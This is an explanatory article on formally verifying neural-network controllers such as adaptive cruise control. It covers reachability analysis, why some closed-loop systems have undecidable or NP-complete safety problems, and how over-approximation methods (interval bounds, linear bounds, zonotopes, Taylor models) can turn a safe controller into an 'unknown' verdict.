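# Formal Verification of Adaptive Learned Controllers: Approximation Error and Uncertain Safety Verdicts

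## What is being verified, and what answers can a verifier give?

A controller is the part of a machine that sets its next action, such as how hard a car brakes or how much insulin a pump delivers. Engineers traditionally write controllers as formulas or lookup tables. A learned controller gets its rules from data instead. It is usually a neural network, a function with many numerical parameters that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs suit the task. This complicates safety certification, because standards such as those for aircraft software ask developers to show that each piece of code behaves exactly as specified. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, point out that a network generally has no full specification to check against. Developers have only a collection of examples, each of which gives the correct output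 for a single input.

Formal verification is the attempt to prove, from a mathematical model of the whole machine, that a stated property holds in every case the model allows. The property here is safety in a narrow sense, meaning that the machine never enters a state its designers have marked as dangerous.

### The closed loop

Adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a safe distance from the car in front, is a convenient example. It is one of 12 test problems in an annual friendly competition between verification tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's latest results. The physical system, or plant, consists of the two cars, and its state is six numbers: the position, speed and acceleration of each car.

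The controller samples this state every tenth of a second. The network receives five numbers (the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the lead car and the relative speed) and returns one, an acceleration command. That command stays in force until the next sample, while both cars move according to their equations of motion, which include air drag. The plant and controller form a closed loop because each command changes the state, which supplies the next input.

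Real controllers also have processing steps and delays around the network, and a proof covers these only if the model includes them. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) models a preprocessing step that turns sensor readings into suitable inputs, such as relative distances, and a postprocessing step that keeps the command within what the actuators can deliver. Clavière and colleagues also allow for computing time by having a command computed during one control period take effect in the next.

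### The safety problem

In the competition's scenario, both cars are driving safely when the lead car suddenly slows down. The verifier checks whether the car behind keeps a safe distance for the next 5 seconds. The safe distance is 10 metres plus the distance the follower would travel in 1.4 seconds at its current speed, which makes 52 metres at 30 metres per second. The lead car starts between 90 and 110 metres along the road at 32 to 32.2 metres per second, and the follower starts between 10 and 11 metres along it at 30 to 30.2 metres per second. The initial gap is therefore between 79 and 100 metres.

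Three ingredients define the formal problem. The initial set I contains every starting state under consideration, here the box that those ranges span; a single point in it is a configuration. The unsafe set E contains the forbidden states, here all those in which the gap is smaller than the safe distance. The horizon T is the length of time that matters, here 5 seconds, or 50 control steps. Write x(t, x₀) for the state of the closed loop at time t after a start at x₀. The reachable set is then

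R = { x(t, x₀) : x₀ in I, 0 ≤ t ≤ T },

and the closed loop is safe exactly when R and E have no state in common: R ∩ E = ∅.

This version assumes a deterministic loop, in which each starting state leads to only one course of events. If the model includes disturbances, R must include every state that can arise under any admissible disturbance, as in the problem that Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) set up in *Closing the Loop*. They and the competition's organisers often also require the system to reach a goal region in time. A proof covers only its time horizon, so a proof over 5 seconds doesn't show that the system is safe in the sixth.

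A test run, on the road or in simulation, follows only one of the infinitely many configurations that the safety problem covers. Trying ten values in each of the four ranges of the cruise-control problem would take 10,000 runs and still establish nothing for certain about the points in between. Checking the corners of the box is not enough either, because the worst case in a nonlinear system need not lie at a corner. Wang and colleagues therefore hold that simulations from sampled starting states cannot provide a formal guarantee for the whole initial set.

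The gap between testing and proof can matter in practice. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found that a neural-network version of a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft could steer an aircraft into a near collision. They then checked how well random simulation would have detected the problem, using batches of 1.5 million encounters. When the aircraft started at different heights and converged, a batch produced 0.07 unsafe runs on average, so most batches would have shown none.

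### Safe, unsafe and unknown

Computing R exactly is impossible in general, and no tool can do it for most learned controllers. Tools instead compute an over-approximation R̂, a set that is guaranteed to contain R but usually also contains states that can never occur. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes the aim as a set that takes little computation to obtain and is guaranteed to include every successor state.

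R can be pictured as an irregular blob on a sheet of paper, R̂ as a rectangle drawn around it, and E as a shaded patch. If the rectangle and the patch do not overlap, the blob cannot touch the patch, so the loop is safe. If they do overlap, the blob may extend into the overlap, in which case the system can fail, or the overlap may lie in an empty corner of the rectangle that no real run reaches. The verifier cannot distinguish these cases because it has computed only the rectangle.

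The same problem can arise with the cruise controller. Suppose, as an invented example, that the car always keeps at least 3 metres more than the safe distance, but the errors in the calculation add up to 5 metres. The computed range of the margin then extends down to −2 metres, inside the unsafe set, although every real run is safe. An unsafe controller with a true margin of −1 metre, analysed with an error of 1 metre, would also give a lower limit of −2 metres.

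A verifier can return three verdicts. "Safe", or verified, means that the over-approximation does not overlap E. "Unsafe", or falsified, requires a counterexample, which is a concrete run of the model that starts in I and enters E. "Unknown" means that the tool has established neither. Akinwande and colleagues state that an inconclusive result from their method does not imply an unsafe system.

Falsification is the search for a counterexample. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) note in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that it is easier than verification because the search need not be exhaustive and can work with fewer assumptions about the system. However, it can return only "unsafe" or no result, and failing to find a counterexample does not prove that the system is safe.

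Tools often combine the two. CORA, a reachability tool from the Technical University of Munich, first simulates random runs. If one breaks the specification, CORA recomputes it with rigorous bounds, because ordinary simulation has numerical errors. If none does, CORA attempts a proof. Sasaki and colleagues list 23 problem instances for CORA in the 2026 competition: 14 verified, 7 falsified and 2 unknown. One of the 14 proofs, for a pole balancing on a cart, holds only for a smaller initial set, with each side cut to 40 per cent of its original length. In one of the unknown instances, a spacecraft docking problem, the simulated runs looked stable, but the computed set grew too fast to be useful for a proof.

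"Unknown" thus describes the analysis, not the controller. Akinwande and colleagues ran six tools on a discrete-time version of the cruise-control problem, using the same network, cars and initial set for each. Five tools proved it safe, taking between half a second and 111 seconds. The sixth, CROWN-Reach, which they had adapted to discrete time, was inconclusive.

Reading "unknown" as "probably safe" would be equally wrong. Bak and Tran analysed a simplified version of the aircraft system that rounds the state to a grid before the network receives it. When their proof attempt failed, they replayed the suspicious starting points in the original system, without rounding, and found near collisions there, usually within a minute of computing.

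A verifier is sound if it never returns "safe" for an unsafe model, and complete if it never returns "unknown". Neither property alone makes a verifier useful, because a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound, and one that chose between "safe" and "unsafe" at random would be complete. Methods based on over-approximation are sound but not complete.

The meaning of "complete" varies somewhat. Clavière and colleagues call an analysis complete if it reports a network as incorrect only when the network really is incorrect. For a tool with only two answers, this amounts to the same thing, because a proof can fail only when the network has a real fault. Bak and Tran call their method sound and complete in a more specific sense, meaning that with ever finer rounding it eventually either proves the rounded system safe or finds a failure in the original system. They add that proving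 the rounded system safe does not prove the original safe.

Soundness is also relative to the model. If an analysis computes the reachable states only at separate instants, its "safe" verdict is correct for those instants, but it could miss a collision between them. Clavière and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier analysis of the same aircraft system. Bak and Tran also check only once per second, a simplification they say others could remove.

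A verifier can give separate verdicts for different parts of the initial set. Clavière and colleagues divided theirs into 198,764 cells, analysed each one, and proved the aircraft system safe for 90.3 per cent of the set by volume, a share called the coverage. The other 9.7 per cent is unknown, because their procedure neither proved those cells safe nor searched for counterexamples. Coverage is not the probability that the system is safe, because the unproved cells may also be safe, and real encounters may fall into them more or less often than their volume suggests.

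The result from Clavière and colleagues does not contradict the near collisions that Bak and Tran found, because the two studies covered different initial sets. Clavière and colleagues fixed the speeds of both aircraft, whereas Bak and Tran let them vary over the full operating range.

### A network alone and a network in its loop

Much of the research on verifying neural networks addresses the simpler problem of open-loop verification, which leaves out the plant and checks a relation between the network's inputs and outputs in a single execution. For the aircraft system, one well-known open-loop property requires the network to command a turn whenever an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Closed-loop verification checks what happens when the network's outputs act on the plant over successive steps.

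Proving the first kind of property does not prove the second. For example, a network might provably brake whenever the gap to the next car is under 12 metres. If the car starts braking at 12 metres, while closing in at 8 metres per second, and slows by 2 metres per second squared, it needs 8² / (2 × 2) = 16 metres to match the other car's speed, so it crashes. The network still meets its specification on every input, but the specification does not cover how the car responds to the brakes.

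Bak and Tran found this pattern in the aircraft networks, which had been a standard test case for open-loop methods for years. In one of their counterexamples, the system commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but its own aircraft flies too slowly to get clear. In another, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turns it back. These failures occurred even with perfect sensors, immediate execution of every command and an intruder that flies straight. The networks were an early prototype, so the finding settles the logical point but does not extend to later versions of the system.

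A closed loop can also be safe even if its network gives a terrible output for some input, because the loop may never produce that input.

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) argues that a human designer has to choose the input-output properties, with no principled way to know which ones suffice, and proposes using a model of the plant to determine which outputs are safe. Ivanov, Weimer and Alur (2018), in *Verisig*, observe that the network-only methods of the time handled piecewise-linear constraints, which cannot express nonlinear plant dynamics. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, explains that feedback also makes the analysis harder, because the network's outputs influence its next inputs and any imprecision about the outputs compounds over time.

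### Frozen, updated and learning controllers

The formal problem above treats the network as a fixed function. This fits a frozen controller, which finished training before deployment and no longer changes. Clavière and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and the competition's benchmarks also use networks trained in advance. The cruise controller is called "adaptive" because it adapts speed to traffic, but its network's parameters are fixed too.

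Other controllers change only when the manufacturer retrains the network, perhaps on data from the field, and releases new parameters. Each release is a different function, so a proof about one does not carry over to the next without further argument. Sometimes a detected fault prompts the update. Manganaris and colleagues describe research on repairing networks by locating and retraining the components responsible for a fault, but they find that it mostly deals with classifiers and similar networks and needs more development before it suits robots in complex physical settings.

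A controller that learns during operation changes its parameters θ in response to what the plant does, whereas a frozen controller keeps them constant. When θ changes, it becomes part of the state, so a verifier has to follow both the plant's state x and θ through time, as the pair (x, θ). A network the size of the cruise controller's, with five layers of 20 neurons, has roughly 1,800 parameters, while the two cars have six state variables.

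Most published proofs concern controllers whose parameters no longer change. Everett's tutorial cites a call for future engineering systems to learn and adapt online, but its methods analyse networks that have already been trained. Unless a paper states otherwise, a "safe" verdict in this literature applies to one fixed set of parameters.

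## Why can safety not be decided exactly for every learned controller?

An exact verifier would be both sound and complete, so it would never return "unknown". No such program exists for some classes of closed-loop systems. For other classes one exists, but it may take impractically long on some inputs. The theorems that establish these limits cover different systems and time horizons, and a limit that holds for one class often does not apply to a slightly narrower one.

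### Hybrid systems over unlimited time

A closed loop combines continuous motion with discrete switching. In the cruise-control problem, the cars move continuously while the command changes in steps. Clavière and colleagues explain that the aircraft system also switches between several networks, because its previous command determines which one runs next. The standard model of such a system is a hybrid automaton, which has a finite number of modes. Each mode has its own equations for the continuous variables, and conditions on those variables determine when the system may jump to another mode. A thermostat, for example, has a heating mode in which the temperature rises and an idle mode in which it falls.

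The reachability problem is to determine whether any run from the initial set enters a given set of states, such as the unsafe set. Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues introduced the hybrid automaton model in *Hybrid Automata* and reported that reachability is undecidable even for very restricted classes of it, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every instance in finite time.

The usual proof uses a counter machine, a simple computer whose program is a numbered list of instructions and whose memory is two counters that hold whole numbers. An instruction can add one to a counter, subtract one, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. The last line stops the machine. Counter machines can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can determine for every such machine whether it will ever stop.

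A hybrid automaton can simulate a counter machine. It has a mode for each program line and stores a count of n as the value 1/2ⁿ of a continuous variable, so that 0, 1 and 2 become 1, 1/2 and 1/4. Adding one halves the variable, and subtracting one doubles it. If the mode for the last line is labeled "unsafe", the automaton reaches an unsafe state exactly when the program stops. An algorithm that decided safety for all hybrid automata would therefore also decide whether any given program stops, which no algorithm can do.

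This construction puts all the difficulty into the plant, whereas *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) puts it into the learned controller. The network consists of rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that compute ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. It receives the current line p and the two counters, and returns their next values. The plant only adopts this output as its new state.

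To carry out the right instruction, the network has to recognise which line it is on. A few ReLUs are enough for this. For whole numbers, the expression

ReLU(p − k + 1) − 2 ReLU(p − k) + ReLU(p − k − 1)

equals 1 if p = k and 0 otherwise, so it can switch the instruction on line k on or off. Schilling and Zimmermann need only six hidden layers, whole-number weights and a single starting state, (0, 0, 0). A frozen controller can therefore make safety undecidable without a complicated plant or a large initial set. Their theorem does require an unlimited number of control steps and counters that can grow without bound.

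The problem is still partly solvable when the plant follows linear equations in each mode, as in some models of adaptive cruise control. For such plants, Schilling and Zimmermann give a procedure that checks one more control step at a time. It eventually finds the step at which an unsafe loop fails but runs forever if the loop is safe, so the problem is called semi-decidable.

Several restricted classes of hybrid automaton are decidable. In a timed automaton, every continuous variable is a clock that runs at rate 1, and the conditions for jumps compare clocks only with constants. Rectangular automata are more general, because each variable may change at any rate within a given interval, such as 1 to 2. They are "initialised" if a variable gets a fresh value whenever its interval changes. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) gave an algorithm for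 initialised rectangular automata whose memory use grows only polynomially with problem size. It also showed that adding a single stopwatch, a clock that can pause, to timed automata is enough to make them undecidable.

The cruise-control problem falls outside these classes because a car's position changes at a rate equal to its speed, which is itself a variable. Engineers can approximate such motion with rectangular automata, but generally not with initialised ones. Henzinger and Raskin (2000) call the rectangular model the minimal extension of timed automata that allows such approximation, so they consider its undecidability the clearest sign of what algorithms cannot do for continuous systems.

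### What a finite horizon changes

Practical safety problems usually have a finite horizon, such as the 5 seconds of the cruise-control problem. A finite horizon does not always make safety decidable, because a hybrid automaton can switch modes any number of times within 5 seconds and so fit a long computation into a short time. *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011) shows that a time limit makes reachability decidable for rectangular automata whose variables never decrease. If variables may both rise and fall, the problem stays undecidable. The follow-up paper *Time-bounded Reachability for Hybrid Automata* (2012) proves that the decidable case is complete for the complexity class NEXPTIME, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it.

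A sampled controller avoids this problem because it acts only a fixed number of times, 50 in the cruise-control problem. If the network consists of ReLUs and the plant is linear in each mode, a program can compute the reachable states at the sampling instants exactly. Each step turns a polyhedron, a region with flat faces, into finitely many polyhedra, and after 50 steps the program can compare all of them with the unsafe set. Safety is decidable in this case, but the number of polyhedra may be enormous.

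### One pass through a ReLU network

The polyhedra multiply because each ReLU is either active, when its input is positive, or inactive, when its input is negative. Once the state of every neuron is fixed, the whole network is a linear function. A linear program, which computers can solve efficiently, can then determine whether any input that produces those states leads to a forbidden output.

A network with n ReLUs has 2ⁿ conceivable patterns. The cruise controller has 100 ReLUs, which gives 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, patterns. A computer checking a billion patterns per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

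Many of these patterns can never occur. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) illustrate their method with a network of two hidden neurons that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which always equals x. In principle it has four patterns, but x and −x cannot both be positive, and both neurons are off only at x = 0, so two patterns cover every other input.

The number of patterns that can occur depends on the number of inputs and layers. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) counts them by following how each layer cuts the input space into smaller regions. With five inputs, a single layer of 100 neurons creates at most about 79 million regions, which a computer could check one by one. Splitting the same neurons into five layers of 20 raises this upper limit to about 5 × 10²¹, which is far too many to check.

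A cleverer method might avoid checking the regions separately, but Katz and colleagues showed that no method is likely to be fast in every case. They proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input in a given range that produces an output in a given range is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it.

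Their proof translates a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate this clause:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)).

For each clause, the network computes 1 if at least one part of the clause holds and 0 otherwise, then adds up the results. Its output can equal the number of clauses only if the 3-SAT puzzle has a solution, so a fast method for verifying networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

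The published proof by Katz and colleagues had gaps. A network's inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, and the component they added to keep inputs close to 0 or 1 also accepts 0.5. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired the proof and strengthened the result by showing that finding a forbidden output is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP, even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

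Verification is NP-complete but still decidable, because trying every pattern eventually gives the correct answer. Because it is NP-complete, a polynomial-time algorithm for every instance would prove that P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most researchers doubt that P = NP, but the question was still open in December 2026. NP-completeness alone therefore does not prove that verification takes exponential time or that any particular network is hard to verify.

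Froese and colleagues prove a sharper limit under a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is roughly that 3-SAT takes exponential time. If the hypothesis holds, no method can do much better in the worst case than listing the regions one by one. They also show that approximating a network's largest output to within any constant factor is NP-hard, so accepting an approximate answer does not necessarily make the problem easy.

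All these results concern fixed weights. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that verification becomes hard even for networks without ReLUs if the weights may vary within a tolerance. This result matters for controllers that keep learning.

### The network repeated at every control step

In a closed loop, the network runs again at every control step, and its neurons can form a new on/off pattern each time. Over 50 steps, a network of 100 neurons goes through 5,000 on/off states, so the number of conceivable patterns rises from about 10³⁰ for one step to about 10¹⁵⁰⁵. A verifier can treat the loop as one very deep network made of 50 copies of the controller with a model of the plant between them. Froese and colleagues prove that verification is NP-hard even for networks with a single input if the number of layers is unlimited.

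Their theorem allows every layer to be different, whereas a control loop repeats the same layers. In *On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability*, Bazille, Bournez and colleagues (2016) studied the repetition of a single continuous piecewise linear function, the kind that ReLU networks compute. They show that it is NP-complete, even in two dimensions, to decide whether any point of a starting region reaches a target region within a given number of steps.

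The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is to determine whether some of the numbers in a given list add up to a target. The digits of one coordinate record which numbers to include, and the other coordinate holds the running total. At each step, the function reads one digit, adds the corresponding number if the digit calls for it, and removes the digit. With 50 numbers there are 2⁵⁰ possible choices, about 10¹⁵, and the starting region contains a point for each. Starting points that are almost identical can therefore lead to different outcomes many steps later, so a small, simple-looking starting region can be hard to verify.

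Rounding makes the problem decidable, but the computation can still take too long to be useful. A digital controller works with numbers of finite precision, so a model that rounds every value has finitely many states, and a program can in principle explore them all, even without a time limit. Bazille and colleagues find that reachability with rounding is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. These problems are at least as hard as those in NP.

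### Deciding up to a tolerance

Nonlinear plants add a further difficulty. The equations for an aircraft's path contain sines and cosines, and a formula that combines sine with addition and multiplication can encode undecidable problems about whole numbers. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *Delta-Decidability over the Reals*, point out that these undecidability results assume exact answers, whereas engineers usually work with numerical approximations. They show that the problem becomes decidable if every variable stays within fixed bounds and the answer may be off by a small tolerance δ that the user chooses.

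To apply this to the cruise controller, define the margin as the gap minus the safe distance. The loop is unsafe if the following statement is true: "for some starting state in I and some time up to T, the margin is below 0". Its weakened version replaces 0 by δ: "for some starting state in I and some time up to T, the margin is below δ". An algorithm of the kind that Gao and colleagues describe always ends with one of two answers:

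- "Unsatisfiable" means that the original statement is false. No run of the model is unsafe, so the verdict is "safe".
- "δ-satisfiable" means that the weakened statement is true. Some run comes within δ of being unsafe or actually is unsafe, and the answer does not reveal which.

In the proof, m is the smallest margin over all starting states and times. A computer can approximate m as closely as required, but if m is exactly 0, no approximation with finitely many digits can rule out that it is slightly above or below 0. The algorithm therefore avoids comparing m with 0. Leaving aside a rounding step, it computes m with an error of less than δ/4 and compares the result with δ/2. If the result is at least δ/2, m is above δ/4 and the loop is safe. A smaller result guarantees only that m is below 3δ/4, so the loop may be safe or unsafe.

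Suppose δ is 0.4 metres. The algorithm then computes the margin with an error of less than 0.1 metres and compares the result with 0.2 metres. It always returns "unsatisfiable" for a true margin of 3 metres and "δ-satisfiable" for a true margin of −1 metre. If the true margin is 0.15 metres, the computed value may lie anywhere between 0.05 and 0.25 metres, so the algorithm may return either answer. Both are correct, because the loop is safe but also comes within 0.4 metres of being unsafe. Gao and colleagues call this overlap the "grey area".

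A smaller δ shrinks the grey area but never removes it. A user also cannot generally test in advance whether a problem lies outside it. Gao and colleagues prove that if the exact problem is undecidable, then so is the question of whether its answer would stay the same under a change of δ.

If the formula describes the motion by equations that link one control step to the next, the tolerance loosens these equations as well as the safety margin. An equation f = 0 becomes |f| ≤ δ, so the run that the solver finds may deviate slightly from the model at each step, and the deviations can add up. Because the real model may be unable to produce this run, a "δ-satisfiable" answer counts as "unknown" until someone confirms a real counterexample.

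The solver dReal implements this theory by combining logical search with numerical methods. dReach, a tool built on dReal, translates runs of a hybrid system with a limited number of mode changes into formulas for dReal. According to *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014), dReal also produces logical proofs of its answers, which a separate program can check. Checking is most useful for "unsatisfiable" answers, which serve as safety proofs.

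Allowing a tolerance makes these problems decidable, but they can still be hard to solve. Gao and colleagues find that the δ-version is NP-complete when the question is only whether a formula with exponentials and sines has a solution. It is PSPACE-complete if the formula contains differential equations of a common well-behaved type. A controller that acts 50 times in a row creates a long chain of functions, each applied to the result of the one before. Gao and colleagues add that evaluating such a chain can take time exponential in its length.

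### Why many individual systems can still be verified

Undecidability and NP-completeness are properties of whole classes of problems. Any single closed loop is either safe or unsafe, and the proof may be short. If a tool finds a region that contains every initial state and no unsafe state, and the loop cannot leave that region, then the loop is safe for all time, even though safety over unlimited time is undecidable in general. The theorems imply only that no method can find such a proof, or a counterexample, for every loop.

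The hard examples in the proofs are also unusual networks that encode a computer program or a logic puzzle, whereas a trained controller usually responds to its inputs in a fairly regular way. Trained controllers may therefore be easier to verify than these examples, but no known test separates easy networks from hard ones in advance. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) reports that adding random noise to a network's parameters does not make exact verification easy.

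Katz and colleagues tested how much easier verification is in practice than in the worst case, using the 45 networks of the aircraft system. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ conceivable on/off patterns. Their algorithm, Reluplex, first looks for a solution while letting some neurons temporarily break the ReLU rule, then corrects them one at a time. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case for a neuron only when these corrections keep failing, and many neurons never needed a split. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of the networks, including that one network never advises a turn when the intruder is far enough away. These were open-loop properties, so the proofs did not have to follow the network over repeated control steps.

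Splits are often unnecessary because the initial set limits what each neuron can receive. If a neuron's input always lies between 2 and 5, the neuron is always on and behaves like a linear function. If such bounds settle 90 of 100 neurons, the remaining 10 have 1,024 on/off patterns, which a computer can check with one linear program each. Sälzer and Lange prove more generally that verification takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however large the rest of the network is.

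Many closed-loop tools save more time by not splitting the unsettled neurons. They replace each one with a simple range of possible outputs and carry the resulting set forward from step to step. This helps explain how most of the tools that Akinwande and colleagues compared could prove the cruise controller safe despite its huge number of conceivable patterns. The method is not complete, however, because the ranges include outputs that the network never produces.

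## How does abstraction turn a safe controller into an "unknown" result?

Tools that carry a set of states forward from step to step use an abstraction, a simpler model that includes every behaviour of the original system and possibly more. A safety proof for the abstraction also holds for the original system. But a failure may be a run that only the abstraction can produce, which *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) calls a spurious counterexample.

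### Pushing a set through the loop

Most closed-loop tools share a scheme that Wang and colleagues call set propagation. The tool starts with the initial set, X₀ = I, and repeats three steps for every control period i:

1. Compute a set Uᵢ that contains every command the network can give for a state in Xᵢ.
2. Move the plant forward by one control period, from the states in Xᵢ and under the commands in Uᵢ, and add everything it passes through to the over-approximation R̂.
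3. Enclose the states at the end of the period in a new set Xᵢ₊₁.

After the last period, the tool compares R̂ with the unsafe set. The procedure is sound because every set contains all the real states and commands. However, the tool treats any extra states in Xᵢ₊₁ as real in the next round, so it computes commands for them and moves them forward too.

Extra states also arise in step 2 if the tool pairs every state with every command. Suppose the gap to the car in front may be between 60 and 100 metres, and the network brakes at 60 metres and accelerates at 100. The set of commands then includes both, so the tool has to consider a car that accelerates at 60 metres, which the controller would never command. Wang and colleagues report that early methods, which combined simple ranges for the network's output with an existing tool for the plant, had large errors mainly because they ignored this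 link between state and command.

### A safe loop with an "unknown" verdict

A one-dimensional example shows how quickly the error can grow. The plant is xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + uₖ, and the controller is uₖ = −0.5xₖ. The state starts anywhere in [−1, 1], and the loop is unsafe if |x| exceeds 2. Substituting the controller into the plant gives xₖ₊₁ = 0.5xₖ, so the state halves at every step and the loop is safe for all time.

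Suppose a tool stores only an interval for each quantity. The sum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [a + c, b + d], which is correct if the two quantities can vary independently.

- In step 1, x lies in [−1, 1] and u in [−0.5, 0.5], so the tool computes [−1.5, 1.5] for the next state. The true range is [−0.5, 0.5].
- In step 2, x lies in [−1.5, 1.5] and u in [−0.75, 0.75], so the tool computes [−2.25, 2.25]. The true range is [−0.25, 0.25].

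The computed range now overlaps the unsafe set, so the verdict is "unknown". The run that causes the overlap starts at x = 1 and receives the commands +0.5 and then +0.75, reaching x = 2.25. This is a spurious counterexample, because the controller's actual command at x = 1 is −0.5.

The same calculation works for any starting interval, or cell, with centre c and radius r. If x lies between c − r and c + r, then u lies between −0.5c − 0.5r and −0.5c + 0.5r. Adding the lower ends and the upper ends gives a next state between 0.5c − 1.5r and 0.5c + 1.5r. The centre halves, as it should, but the radius grows by a factor of 1.5 when it should also halve. After k steps the computed radius is 3ᵏ times too large: 9 times after two steps and 59,049 times after ten.

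Cutting the initial set into smaller cells reduces r but not the growth factor. Even with cells of radius 0.01, the computed range reaches the unsafe set at step 14.

A stronger controller makes the problem worse. With u = −0.9x, the true state shrinks to a tenth of its previous value at each step, while the computed radius grows by a factor of 1.9. Feedback stabilises the loop because the command opposes the state, and an analysis that treats the two as independent misses this effect. The remedy is to use sets that record how the quantities depend on one another.

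### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation, the method behind the CROWN family of verifiers, replaces each neuron by two straight lines that enclose its output. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* gives the lines for a ReLU whose input z may lie anywhere between l < 0 and h > 0:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l),

where α is any slope between 0 and 1. If the input cannot change sign, the bounds are exact. The verifier starts from the quantity it wants to bound and works backwards, replacing each layer by its lines until only the original inputs remain. The result is a linear formula in the inputs, so it still records how the output depends on them.

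The controller in the example can be written as a network with two neurons, u = −0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x). For x in [−1, 1], both neurons can switch. The upper line for ReLU(−x) is 0.5(1 − x), and the lower line for ReLU(x) is αx, which gives

x + u ≤ x − 0.5αx + 0.25(1 − x) = (0.75 − 0.5α)x + 0.25.

The right-hand side is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1 − 0.5α. By symmetry, the next state lies between −(1 − 0.5α) and 1 − 0.5α. A slope of 0 gives [−1, 1], a slope of 0.5 gives [−0.75, 0.75], and a slope of 1 gives the true range, [−0.5, 0.5]. None of these ranges is wider than the starting interval, so repeating the step never reaches the unsafe set and the verdict is "safe".

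This works only if the verifier bounds x + u as a single expression. If it uses the lines only to find a range for u and then adds that range to the range of x, the result is again at least as wide as [−1.5, 1.5]. The tutorial therefore treats the controller and plant together as one function. For reachability over several steps, it encloses the result of each step in a box and starts the next step from that box, which discards any relation between the state variables.

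### Zonotopes and Taylor models

A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, called generators, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1:

Z = { c + ε₁g₁ + … + εₘgₘ : −1 ≤ εᵢ ≤ 1 }.

Quantities that depend on each other share factors. In the example, x = ε and u = −0.5ε, so x + u is exactly 0.5ε. Zonotopes handle every linear operation without error, including rotations. For a curved function, the tool uses a linear approximation and adds a new generator to cover the error. Polynomial zonotopes also allow powers and products of the factors, so they can follow curved sets more closely.

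A Taylor model consists of a polynomial p and a remainder interval J, and the true value always lies in p + J. Wang and colleagues write the polynomial in terms of the starting state, so it describes approximately where each starting state ends up. They call this a functional over-approximation, unlike a range over-approximation, which gives only the set of possible states. Functional over-approximations work better with large initial sets, nonlinear plants and long horizons, but calculating with polynomials in many variables takes a lot of computation. Of the tools they compare, POLAR-Express and Verisig 2.0 compute functional over-approximations, while CORA, JuliaReach, NNV and RINO compute ranges.

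In the example, the Taylor model after k steps is 0.5ᵏx₀ with no remainder. But a real network is curved, so the polynomial only approximates it. Suppose the approximation is off by up to 0.01 at every step and the tool treats remainders as ordinary intervals. The polynomial part still halves at each step, but the remainder's radius grows from ρ to 1.5ρ + 0.01 because the tool again adds an interval to its own negative half. The verdict becomes "unknown" at step 12. If the tool also tracked the remainder's dependence, the radius would instead change from ρ to 0.5ρ + 0.01 and would never exceed 0.02.

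A polynomial that fits a function more closely does not always give a tighter result. Wang and colleagues compare two polynomials for the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that many networks use in place of the ReLU. The polynomials' worst errors are about 0.00019 and 0.00024. For the same uncertain input, however, the more accurate polynomial has a remainder of about ±0.047, while the less accurate one has a remainder of about ±0.025. POLAR-Express therefore computes both results for each neuron and keeps the one with the smaller remainder.

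### The wrapping effect

With two or more state variables, a box can also grow because it does not fit the shape of the true set. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) shows this with a classic example by the mathematician Ramon Moore, in which the state moves around a circle, as it does for a frictionless swinging weight. The starting states form a square with sides of 0.1, which turns over time but keeps its size.

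After a turn of 45°, the square stands on one corner. The smallest upright box around it has sides of 0.1 × √2, or about 0.14. If the tool keeps only this box, the next turn rotates the larger box, which needs a still larger one around it. A turn by an angle θ multiplies the width by |cos θ| + |sin θ|. Eight turns of 45° make a full circle and bring the true square back to where it started, but the computed box has grown by a factor of (√2)⁸ = 16, to a width of 1.6.

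Smaller steps do not help, because the tool then has to draw a new box more often. Over a full circle, the box grows about 200-fold with 36 turns of 10°, and the growth factor approaches e^(2π), or about 535, as the steps shrink towards zero.

This growth is called the wrapping effect. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) describes it as the overestimation caused by repeatedly enclosing a set in a simple shape, and notes that the computed size can grow exponentially while the true set stays small.

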